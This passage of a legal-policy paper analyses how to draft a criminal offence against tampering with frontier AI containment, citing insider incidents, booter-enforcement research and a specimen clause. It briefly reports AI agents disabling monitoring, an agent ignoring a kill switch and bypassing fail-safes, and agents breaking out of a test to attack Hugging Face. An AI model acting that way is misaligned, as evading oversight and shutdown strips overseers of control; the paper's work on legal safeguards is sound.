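Duties on developers also leave a gap. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez suggest that states might limit criminal liability to people who fall short of state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures to control the risks. Duties limited in this way, like Slabe's proposed offence for companies, would not cover an employee who defeated a careful developer's controls. A legislature that adopted such duties would therefore still have a reason to consider a ban on tampering.

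### Known cases of tampering by insiders

Few cases are public, and their legal outcomes vary widely.

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI promised more checks on what its employees could change. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, and that it has since published Grok's system prompts.

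Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible. The company had an obvious interest in blaming a rogue employee, and its statement is the only evidence that the change was unauthorised. If the statement is accurate, existing law was probably adequate. US computer-misuse law defines damage to include impairing the "integrity" of data, and rewriting a chatbot's instructions without permission fits that definition better than switching off a monitor does.

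ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued an intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) describes an internal notice from November 2024 that accused the intern, Tian Keyu, of writing and altering code to attack his own team's model training that June and July. The notice gave his motive as dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources.

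According to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, the court of first instance treated the case as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his intern wages. 杨 adds that his conduct fell short of a crime, but a civil court could not have convicted him, so the ruling is weak evidence that prosecutors had no case.

The extent of the sabotage is disputed. Tian says he had a chatbot write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs, and that he used it about five times in roughly ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's work. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that people involved say two projects suffered for four months. It also reports that ByteDance has appealed. Even on Tian's account, a British prosecutor would have a good case under section 3, because Tian deliberately impaired a program and can hardly have thought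 he was allowed to.

星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes another case in which a Chinese engineer went to prison. Prosecutors call it Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. The engineer, identified only as Wang, worked in his company's AI drama department, which had moved its files to new servers and told staff that the department would lose its right to use the old ones. In September 2024 he logged in to the old servers with a password that still worked and entered a command to delete another department's files. It ran for 17 hours before anyone noticed and erased 89 terabytes of data, including models and training material.

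Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to run an acquaintance's model on the company's computers and wanted the storage space. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, a general offence that does not mention AI. The court also ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

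Wang's case supports relying on existing law, but only for the kind of harm that such law has always covered, because he destroyed data. Neither he nor Tian made a model more dangerous to the public, and whoever changed Grok's instructions made it offensive rather than able to escape. None of these cases is a clear example of the conduct that a new offence would mainly target, which is an employee weakening the containment of a dangerous model. OpenAI reported disabled monitoring in 2026, but its AI agents, not an employee, had disabled it.

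That absence is only weak evidence that such tampering is rare. The Grok and Wang incidents were noticed because Grok's users posted its strange answers online and Wang's colleagues lost their files. Switching off a monitor has no immediate effect for anyone to notice, and a developer that discovers it later has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### Does enforcement deter computer crime?

The best evidence comes from police action against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. A customer pays perhaps $10 to $20 a month, and the site floods whatever targets they choose with traffic until the targets go offline. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

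*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used two datasets on attacks. The first covered five years from 2014 and came from decoy machines that record a common type of attack, in which the attacker bounces traffic off other people's computers. The second came from the running totals of attacks that booters display to impress customers. The researchers modelled weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for seasonal changes such as school holidays. They then measured how far the numbers fell below the model's prediction after each police action.

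The model is a negative binomial regression, so its coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for the FBI's December 2018 operation was −0.393, which means attacks ran at about two-thirds of the expected number (e^(−0.393) ≈ 0.675).

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on a larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more. The researchers used four sets of attack data and 20.7 million recorded requests to the seized addresses.

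| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests and seizure of 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
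| Seizure of 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Seizure of 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Enforcement therefore reduced the number of attacks, but never for longer than about three months. More than half of the booter sites seized in December 2022 returned at new addresses after a median of one day, although those addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that the replacement address for one site seized in 2018 had been registered six months before the seizure.

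The true effects may be smaller than those in the table. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips in the data and then matched them to events, which makes coincidences easier to mistake for effects. But differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge, as Dutch police had led the operation. Vu and colleagues warn that attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so their figure for December 2022 is an upper limit.

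Court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. In April 2017 a British court gave a 24-month sentence, reduced to 21 months on appeal, to the 19-year-old operator of Titaniumstresser, a booter reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. The sentence was not followed by a significant fall in attacks.

British police rarely took booter customers to court. After the customer database of the booter LizardStresser leaked, police arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others at home to warn them. Collier and colleagues mention one reported court case, in which a 17-year-old received 12 months for an attack and another offence. The man who ran Netspoof and three other booters received a suspended sentence. These outcomes are far below the ten-year maximum for impairing a computer, so a higher maximum for tampering with AI might change little in practice.

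The cheapest measure, an advertising campaign, was one of the most effective. From late December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising. Vu and colleagues seem more accurate in writing that the reduction disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Collier and colleagues call it lasting, but their own data show growth resuming after August 2018.

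Beliefs about booting changed more lastingly than the number of attacks did. Booter operators interviewed in 2014 were unconcerned about the police. Vu and colleagues found that by 2023, people on a large hacking forum no longer generally treated booting as legal, and some operators had left the business because of the risk.

### From booters to AI laboratories

The rapid recovery of the booter market is a poor guide to how insiders would behave. Booter customers are anonymous, numerous and easily replaced, and when their usual site disappears they can find another. By contrast, only a few hundred people control the containment of leading models. Their employers know who they are and can record what they do, and an administrator who finds one laboratory's monitoring too well guarded cannot switch off another's instead.

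Insiders also already have a lot to lose. An engineer who tampers with a system to finish before morning risks a well-paid job, and if that does not stop him, a criminal offence he has barely heard of may not either. But dismissal does not always end a career. Tian has since raised nearly $30 million for his own AI company, at a valuation of $200 million. A criminal record might have made investors more cautious.

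People who work for a foreign state, or who are convinced that a model deserves to be free, are probably the hardest to deter. Wang's case suggests that even an ordinary opportunist may not think about punishment. More than a month after deleting the files, he told his acquaintance that he would do it again.

The lesson most likely to carry over is that people need to know the conduct is a crime. A laboratory can warn every administrator directly each year, which is easier than reaching unknown teenagers through a search engine. It can do this without a new statute where existing law already covers the conduct, as British law does for the disabled monitor. In the United States, it could say only that the conduct is probably a crime.

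Nobody is likely to be able to measure whether a new offence works. Researchers could detect a fall of a fifth in booter attacks because there were tens of thousands each week. Suppose the leading laboratories had two incidents of insider tampering a year in total, and a new law halved that rate. On a simple statistical model, researchers would need a complete record of incidents for about 12 years before the law and 12 years after it to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Legislators would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether the police should be able to get a warrant before a model has harmed anyone.

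They would also have to consider how the offence affects honest employees, because developers depend on staff to report their own mistakes. An engineer who fears prison for leaving the monitoring off for ten minutes may turn it back on and tell nobody, and then no one will check what the model did while it was off.

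## Drafting the offence, element by element

A drafter has to choose the elements of a tampering offence together, because narrowing one element allows another to be broader. If the offence protects only a few very dangerous models, it can treat any escape as a danger, and the prosecution need not prove whom the model might have hurt. An offence that protects every AI system with a password needs a demanding test of danger, or it will cover trivial acts such as adjusting a spam filter. No statute yet settles these questions for frontier models. The most useful definitions come from laws and bills written for other purposes, mostly to determine which developers must publish safety plans and report accidents.

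### The protected system

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and belongs to a group whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two thresholds, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

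| Way of defining the system | Existing example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class | Italy's Article 437-bis | Misses a general-purpose model with no fixed use |
| Training compute | SB 53 and RAISE | Measures the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to danger |
| Developer's revenue | SB 53 and RAISE, for the heavier duties | Leaves out a dangerous model at a small company |
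| Official designation | The American list of protected nuclear facilities | Officials have to keep the list up to date |
| Sealed in fact | British rules on contained use of genetically modified organisms | A fault in the seal may end the protection |

A revenue threshold suits a law that imposes paperwork on developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added one, then set at $100 million, to an earlier version of SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. But a ban on tampering imposes no paperwork on a startup, which is the victim of the offence. With a revenue threshold, an intruder's guilt could depend on the victim's revenue that year. The threshold would also leave out smaller developers, whose models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, as SB 53's findings state. An exemption for universities would similarly leave a university's copy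 of a dangerous model unprotected. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York law expressly exempts academic institutions and SB 53 does not.

Training compute is a better test because it describes the model rather than its owner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, measures compute in money. The computing power must cost more than $100 million "at the prevailing market price of cloud computing". If a developer trains a model with 70 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, the computing costs $140 million and the bill applies. If the price falls to $1, the same computing costs $70 million, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the model is still covered. A regulator can tolerate that uncertainty, but a criminal court would have to resolve it in the defendant's favour.

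Any fixed number will become outdated, so someone needs the power to change it. The Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security revise the definitions every year by rule. A 2025 federal bill would have let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the new definition would have needed Congress's approval by joint resolution. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the legislature each year. American courts let officials fill in the details of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to add drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances.

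SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether a person can know before training that the law will apply, whether the test for this is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are good criteria for a criminal statute too. Training compute meets the first two reasonably well but not the third, because the developer keeps the records.

If the offence protected whatever the developer had in fact sealed, it would need no thresholds, and employees would usually know which environments were sealed. But Anthropic's staff believed that some of their test environments were offline when they were not, and an insider who tampered with one of those could argue that it had never been sealed.

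### The protected measure

The offence can describe the protected controls by what they do or refer to a list that the developer has filed. The Kill Switch Act uses the first method when it refers to "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism". Those words should still cover mechanisms invented later, but an engineer may not know whether a program that records errors for the maintenance team also counts as safety monitoring.

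SB 53 comes close to requiring a list. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders, and how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. New York's version is slightly stricter because the description must be "in detail". Even so, a court could not tell from a framework's commitment to "monitor internal use" whether it covered the particular program an insider stopped.

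A public list of containment measures detailed enough for a prosecution would also help intruders. Both states let developers redact their frameworks for security reasons, provided they keep the full version for five years. A drafter could build on this by requiring developers to keep a confidential register of the measures. Developers would show the register to the staff who work with those measures, so that no employee could go to prison for breaking a rule she wasn't allowed to read.

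Britain has no equivalent document to build on. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists insufficient controls on containment among ten gaps. It includes criminalising the misuse of models among five approaches that may be necessary. A British offence would therefore have to define the systems it covers by their function, or rely on a new duty to file a register.

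### The forbidden act

"Disable" and "remove" are clear, but they don't cover an insider who opens a blocked network connection while the firewall keeps running. "Alter" covers that insider, but it also covers improvements. Adding "bypass" would cover an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. "Weaken" comes closest to a legislature's concern, but giving a new colleague an account weakens security a little, so the word would seem to criminalise ordinary administration.

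Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto (2025) drafted the *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* as a template for Latin American and Caribbean legislatures to adapt. They wrote it for EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme on justice and security, but it represents only their own opinions. Article 8 covers the fraudulent modification of an AI system, or "any voluntary intervention intended to alter the foreseeable functioning" of one. This avoids the dispute over whether a change does damage.

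The model law's article is so narrow that it misses most insiders. One paragraph applies only if the person's "sole purpose" is to commit another offence in the model law, such as fraud or an attack on critical infrastructure. An administrator who wants to finish a job before morning has no such purpose. Even one who plans to sell the weights would probably escape liability, since the model law does not list that as an offence.

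Another paragraph removes the requirement of a criminal purpose if the system makes decisions affecting third parties, as a bank's loan software does. A model in a sealed test environment makes no such decisions, so this paragraph does not cover the insider either. It also seems too broad for the systems it does cover. It refers to a voluntary intervention without mentioning permission, so on a literal reading it covers the bank's engineer when she recalibrates the loan software on her manager's instructions.

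Whether the offence should cover omissions depends on how far containment relies on people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and bypassed several fail-safes until somebody stopped it manually. If the person on duty had ignored the alarm, the result could have been as bad as if they had disabled the switch. But SB 53 requires the developer to follow the framework and places no such duty on the on-call engineer. A drafter who wanted the offence to cover that engineer would have to require the developer to name the post responsible for each control.

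### Whether a chief executive can authorise it

If the owner's consent ruled out the offence, as it does for hacking, a chief executive could order an engineer to turn off the monitoring to save computing power, and neither would be guilty. But if nobody's consent counted, as with removing the guard from a factory saw, nobody could lawfully replace an old monitoring system with a better one.

The practical solution is to make authorisation depend on a procedure. SB 53 does this weakly, by letting a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A chief executive could therefore relax a control and justify it a month later, by which time the model might be gone. A stricter rule would require approval before the change. This could mean that two named people must sign a record of the risk, or that a regulator must consent, as with the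 most dangerous laboratory work on organisms.

Consent from inside the company also shouldn't override a government order. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could order a developer to shut a model down after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. A tampering offence that protected shutdown controls should cover a chief executive who told her staff to disconnect them while the company's request for reconsideration was pending.

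If the law requires two signatures to switch off monitoring, an engineer who does so because the chief executive told him to may sincerely believe that he has permission. Requiring proof that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised would protect the engineer and leave the chief executive, who is more likely to know the procedure, as the person to prosecute.

### The mental element

The mental element that the offence requires for the danger itself determines which insiders are guilty. The table assumes that each insider deliberately switched off the monitoring, knew he had no permission, and created a real risk that the model would escape. It uses the *Model Penal Code*'s definitions, under which a person who acts with a more blameworthy state of mind also satisfies the less demanding requirements.

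| What the insider thought about an escape | Intention required | Knowledge required | Recklessness enough | Gross negligence enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted it to happen | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| He did not want it but was practically certain it would happen | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| He saw a serious risk and went ahead to finish his job | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
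| He never thought about it, though any competent administrator would have | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

In England, a jury could convict the second insider even if the offence required intention, because it may find that he intended a result he foresaw as virtually certain.

The most common kind of insider is probably the one who knows the risk and goes ahead anyway. An offence that requires intention would miss him and catch only saboteurs and spies, whom other laws often cover already. Gross negligence would also catch the insider who never considered the risk, along with the tired engineer who forgot which model was running. Recklessness is the usual compromise, although it excludes people who didn't think about the risk. Prosecutors can partly address that problem with evidence that the insider was aware of it, such as a warning that appeared on his screen before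 he typed the command.

The offence is better drafted to require that the defendant knew she lacked permission, rather than that she was merely reckless about it. If recklessness were enough, an engineer in a disorganised laboratory could be guilty whenever she carried on despite suspecting that an approval had lapsed. Prosecutors can easily prove knowledge where the laboratory has a clear approval system.

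An employee will rarely know how many operations it took to train the model. Because the mental element normally applies to every part of an offence, the statute would have to state that the offence does not require this knowledge. That rule is a little harsh, but it does not criminalise an innocent person, because the employee must still know that he is disabling a safety control without permission.

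### Act, danger or harm

SB 53 and RAISE show how requiring harm narrows a definition. Both laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm.

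That limit may be reasonable for a duty to file reports, but it would defeat the purpose of a tampering offence. An intruder could copy the weights of even the most dangerous model and commit no offence until somebody died. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July would probably not count as loss of control either, because nobody has reported an injury.

One category in SB 53 requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or other controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means, broadly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic uses the same figures in a draft federal bill that it confirmed on 16 October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating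 AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk on that scale.

These figures work better for regulators choosing which models to examine than for a jury. To convict an administrator, the prosecution would have to prove that one night without monitoring created a risk of 50 casualties. Its experts could describe how that might happen but could hardly put a probability on it. Anthropic's draft would also override certain state laws, including some in California. A drafter who likes SB 53's definitions should therefore copy them into the new offence rather than cross-refer to a law that might no longer apply.

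The Kill Switch Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not anyone is harmed. Examples include a model subverting a monitoring mechanism, altering safety restrictions without authorisation, or getting access to its own weights. The bill doesn't list theft of the weights by a person, so a tampering offence would have to add it.

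The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Because that break-in began in a structured test of hacking ability, OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered it. One could reply that an attack on another company's live systems is not part of a test, but a drafter can prevent the argument by exempting only effects that stay inside the test environment.

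### Vague words, tools and published advice

American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to give fair notice or that leaves the police and juries to invent the standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its risk. The court did not doubt that legislatures may use words such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what the defendant actually did. An endangerment offence that a jury applies to what a particular administrator did to a particular model should therefore survive a vagueness challenge.

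A definition based on a system's intelligence is more vulnerable. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "artificial superintelligence". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify which humans or how broad the range must be, and today's models already outperform most people on many tests. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), instead describes the bill's definition as requiring a system to exceed human ability. A system that only equals human ability would therefore be covered under the summary's description but not the report's. That would be a serious ambiguity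 in a criminal statute, though according to the report the bill is unlikely to pass.

Tools raise a different difficulty because the same program can serve a saboteur and a maintenance engineer. The model law punishes people who supply technology for committing its offences. It covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for that purpose, but then limits the article to technologies whose "sole purpose" is criminal. A program that is mainly for disabling monitors but can also restart them after a fault would meet the first test and fail the second. Peralta and colleagues also exempt authorised testing. Their article refers to a purpose "set forth in subsection (vi) of Article 10", but that subsection is about victims who are minors, so the reference looks like a drafting slip.

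Advice is harder still to regulate because it is speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the United States may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Someone who writes that all model weights should be free, and that employees ought to leak them, is normally protected. Practical instructions get less protection, especially if the speaker intends somebody to use them for a crime. The federal law on explosives, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), is a possible template. It punishes teaching people to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular student plans one. A similar clause on containment would cover someone who coaches an administrator through a theft, but not a researcher who publishes a weakness so that developers can fix it.

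Software is partly speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a US federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The same reasoning might extend to a jailbreak prompt, which a person can read and a model will act on. But a court would have good reason to be more careful about restricting plain English than code, because banning sentences looks much more like censorship.

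### Published weights

Most legislators would probably want to exclude models that anybody can download, since few containment measures come with the file. The exclusion should apply only if the developer published the weights. Otherwise a thief could post them online and argue that the model was no longer protected.

The exclusion is hard to reconcile with limits on what a chief executive can authorise. It would be odd to require two signatures before she can switch off monitoring for a night, but let her release the same model's weights permanently on her own. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes open-weight models as difficult to control once released, and lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as another of the gaps it identifies. An offence that protects the public therefore needs a rule on who may publish a dangerous model, even if that rule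 is in a separate law.

### Attempts, conduct abroad and penalties

If the insider types the command to open the blocked connection and the software refuses because nobody has approved it, he has endangered nobody and could be liable only for an attempt. English courts have left some doubt about the mental element an attempt requires. The Court of Appeal once held that recklessness about endangering life was enough for attempted arson, but in *Pace and Rogers* (2014) it appeared to require intention for every element. A drafter who wants to cover the insider should specify the mental element in the statute.

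The model law punishes attempting the offence, or helping someone commit it, in the same way as committing it. It has no express rule for a person who changes their mind. The *Model Penal Code* gives a defence to someone who voluntarily and completely abandons an attempt. In AI containment, this defence gives an administrator who is halfway through an attempt a reason to stop.

Jurisdiction over conduct abroad can be based on where the person acted, where the computer was, who the person was or who was harmed. Under the model law, a country may prosecute an offence committed on its territory, by one of its nationals under certain conditions, or against one of its nationals or residents. Jurisdiction based on the victim is little use for an endangerment offence, which may have no identifiable victim. The model law lets courts hear a case in the place where a harmful event "may occur", but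 only in a separate article that allocates cases among courts. Britain's offence of risking serious damage is better designed, because a significant risk of damage in Britain is enough for jurisdiction. The American state laws are narrower or less clear. Morrison Foerster explain that RAISE covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no express territorial limit and may apply outside California.

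A country also has to get the defendant into court. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a tampering offence that only one country has may be useless against a person in the other. This is the best argument for a shared template. The model law would allow extradition only if prosecutors seek at least two years in prison, so a country whose maximum sentence for the offence is one year could not use that provision.

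Existing proposals differ widely on penalties. RAISE sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. The Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order, but no prison terms. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, including for attempts, and compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Peralta and colleagues give no figures and ask only for sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", including imprisonment.

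One idea in the Kill Switch Act would suit individuals, which is to treat those who report and correct violations more leniently. The Act counts voluntary disclosure in a company's favour and disregards a trivial violation or technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Thirty days is far too long to leave a network connection open, but a rule that rewarded an engineer for restoring the control and reporting the mistake the same day would give her a reason not to hide it.

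### A specimen clause

The following clause illustrates how the choices fit together and is not a recommendation. A real statute would also need exemptions for research and whistleblowing.

1. A person commits an offence if, knowing that he or she has no authorisation, the person disables, removes, alters or bypasses a registered measure on a protected system, and by doing so recklessly creates a significant risk of escape.
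2. A "protected system" is an AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and whose weights the developer has not lawfully published. The person need not know how the developer trained it.
3. A "registered measure" is a control that the developer has entered in a register filed with the regulator, and that restricts access to the weights, limits which computers the model can reach, monitors the model or shuts it down.
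4. An "escape" happens when someone obtains the weights without the developer's permission, or when the model acts on a computer outside the limits in the register.
5. "Authorisation" means written approval from two people whom the register names for that purpose, after they have recorded the risk. No other approval counts, whoever gives it.
6. A person whose post the register makes responsible for a measure also commits the offence by knowingly failing to operate it when the register requires, if the failure recklessly creates a significant risk of escape.
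7. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen if the person intended an escape. A court must reduce the sentence of a person who promptly restores the measure and reports what happened.

The clause defines danger as escape, so the prosecution doesn't have to predict injuries. But this means subsection 2 has to identify the dangerous models, and it does so with a single crude threshold for the computing power used in training. Tampering with a model trained on nine-tenths of that amount would not be an offence under the clause, even if the model were better at hacking than some models above the threshold.

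### The five situations under the clause

The intruder is guilty. She uses a stolen password to bypass a control on access to the weights, knows that she has no permission, and brings about the escape herself. Her intention satisfies the recklessness requirement and raises the maximum sentence to fourteen years. She is guilty even though the developer still has its own copy.

The insider is guilty if the prosecution proves that his act created a significant risk of escape and that he was aware of that risk. Opening the connection alters a registered measure, so the court need not decide whether he "damaged" or "impaired" anything. An engineer who switches off the monitor while the model is idle is probably not guilty, because an idle model is unlikely to escape if its weights are secure by other means.

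A user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal commits no offence, because the clause does not protect refusals. Nor does someone who modifies published weights, because the clause excludes them. When an agent leaves its test environment without help, no human has tampered with a measure. Subsection 6 could still apply to an employee who saw the alarm and knowingly did nothing, but not to one who never noticed it.

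The table shows the effect of changing one element at a time and leaving the rest of the clause as it is.

| Version of the clause | Intruder | Insider | User | Modifier | Unaided agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | Guilty | Guilty if he saw a significant risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | Nobody guilty |
| No risk of escape required | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Nobody guilty |
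| Death or bodily injury required | Not guilty unless someone is hurt | Not guilty unless someone is hurt | Not guilty | Not guilty | Nobody guilty |
| Intention to cause an escape required | Guilty | Not guilty if he only wanted to finish his job | Not guilty | Not guilty | Nobody guilty |
| Refusals and filters also protected | Guilty | Guilty if he saw a significant risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | Nobody guilty |
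| Developer also liable for grossly negligent containment | Guilty | Guilty if he saw a significant risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | Developer guilty if its containment was bad enough |

Requiring injury has the largest effect, because neither the intruder nor the insider can then be convicted until someone has been hurt and it is too late to prevent it, whereas requiring intention rules out convicting only the insider.

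Extending the offence to protect refusals would not change any result by itself, because jailbreaking a hosted chatbot does not normally let the model escape. To convict the user, a legislature would also have to remove the requirement of a risk of escape, and she would then be guilty even if she obtained only a rude poem. To convict the modifier, it would have to make both changes and also remove the exclusion for published weights.

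Letting the owner's informal consent count as authorisation would not affect any of the five, because none of them had that consent. But it would acquit a chief executive who orders the monitoring turned off for a night to save money.
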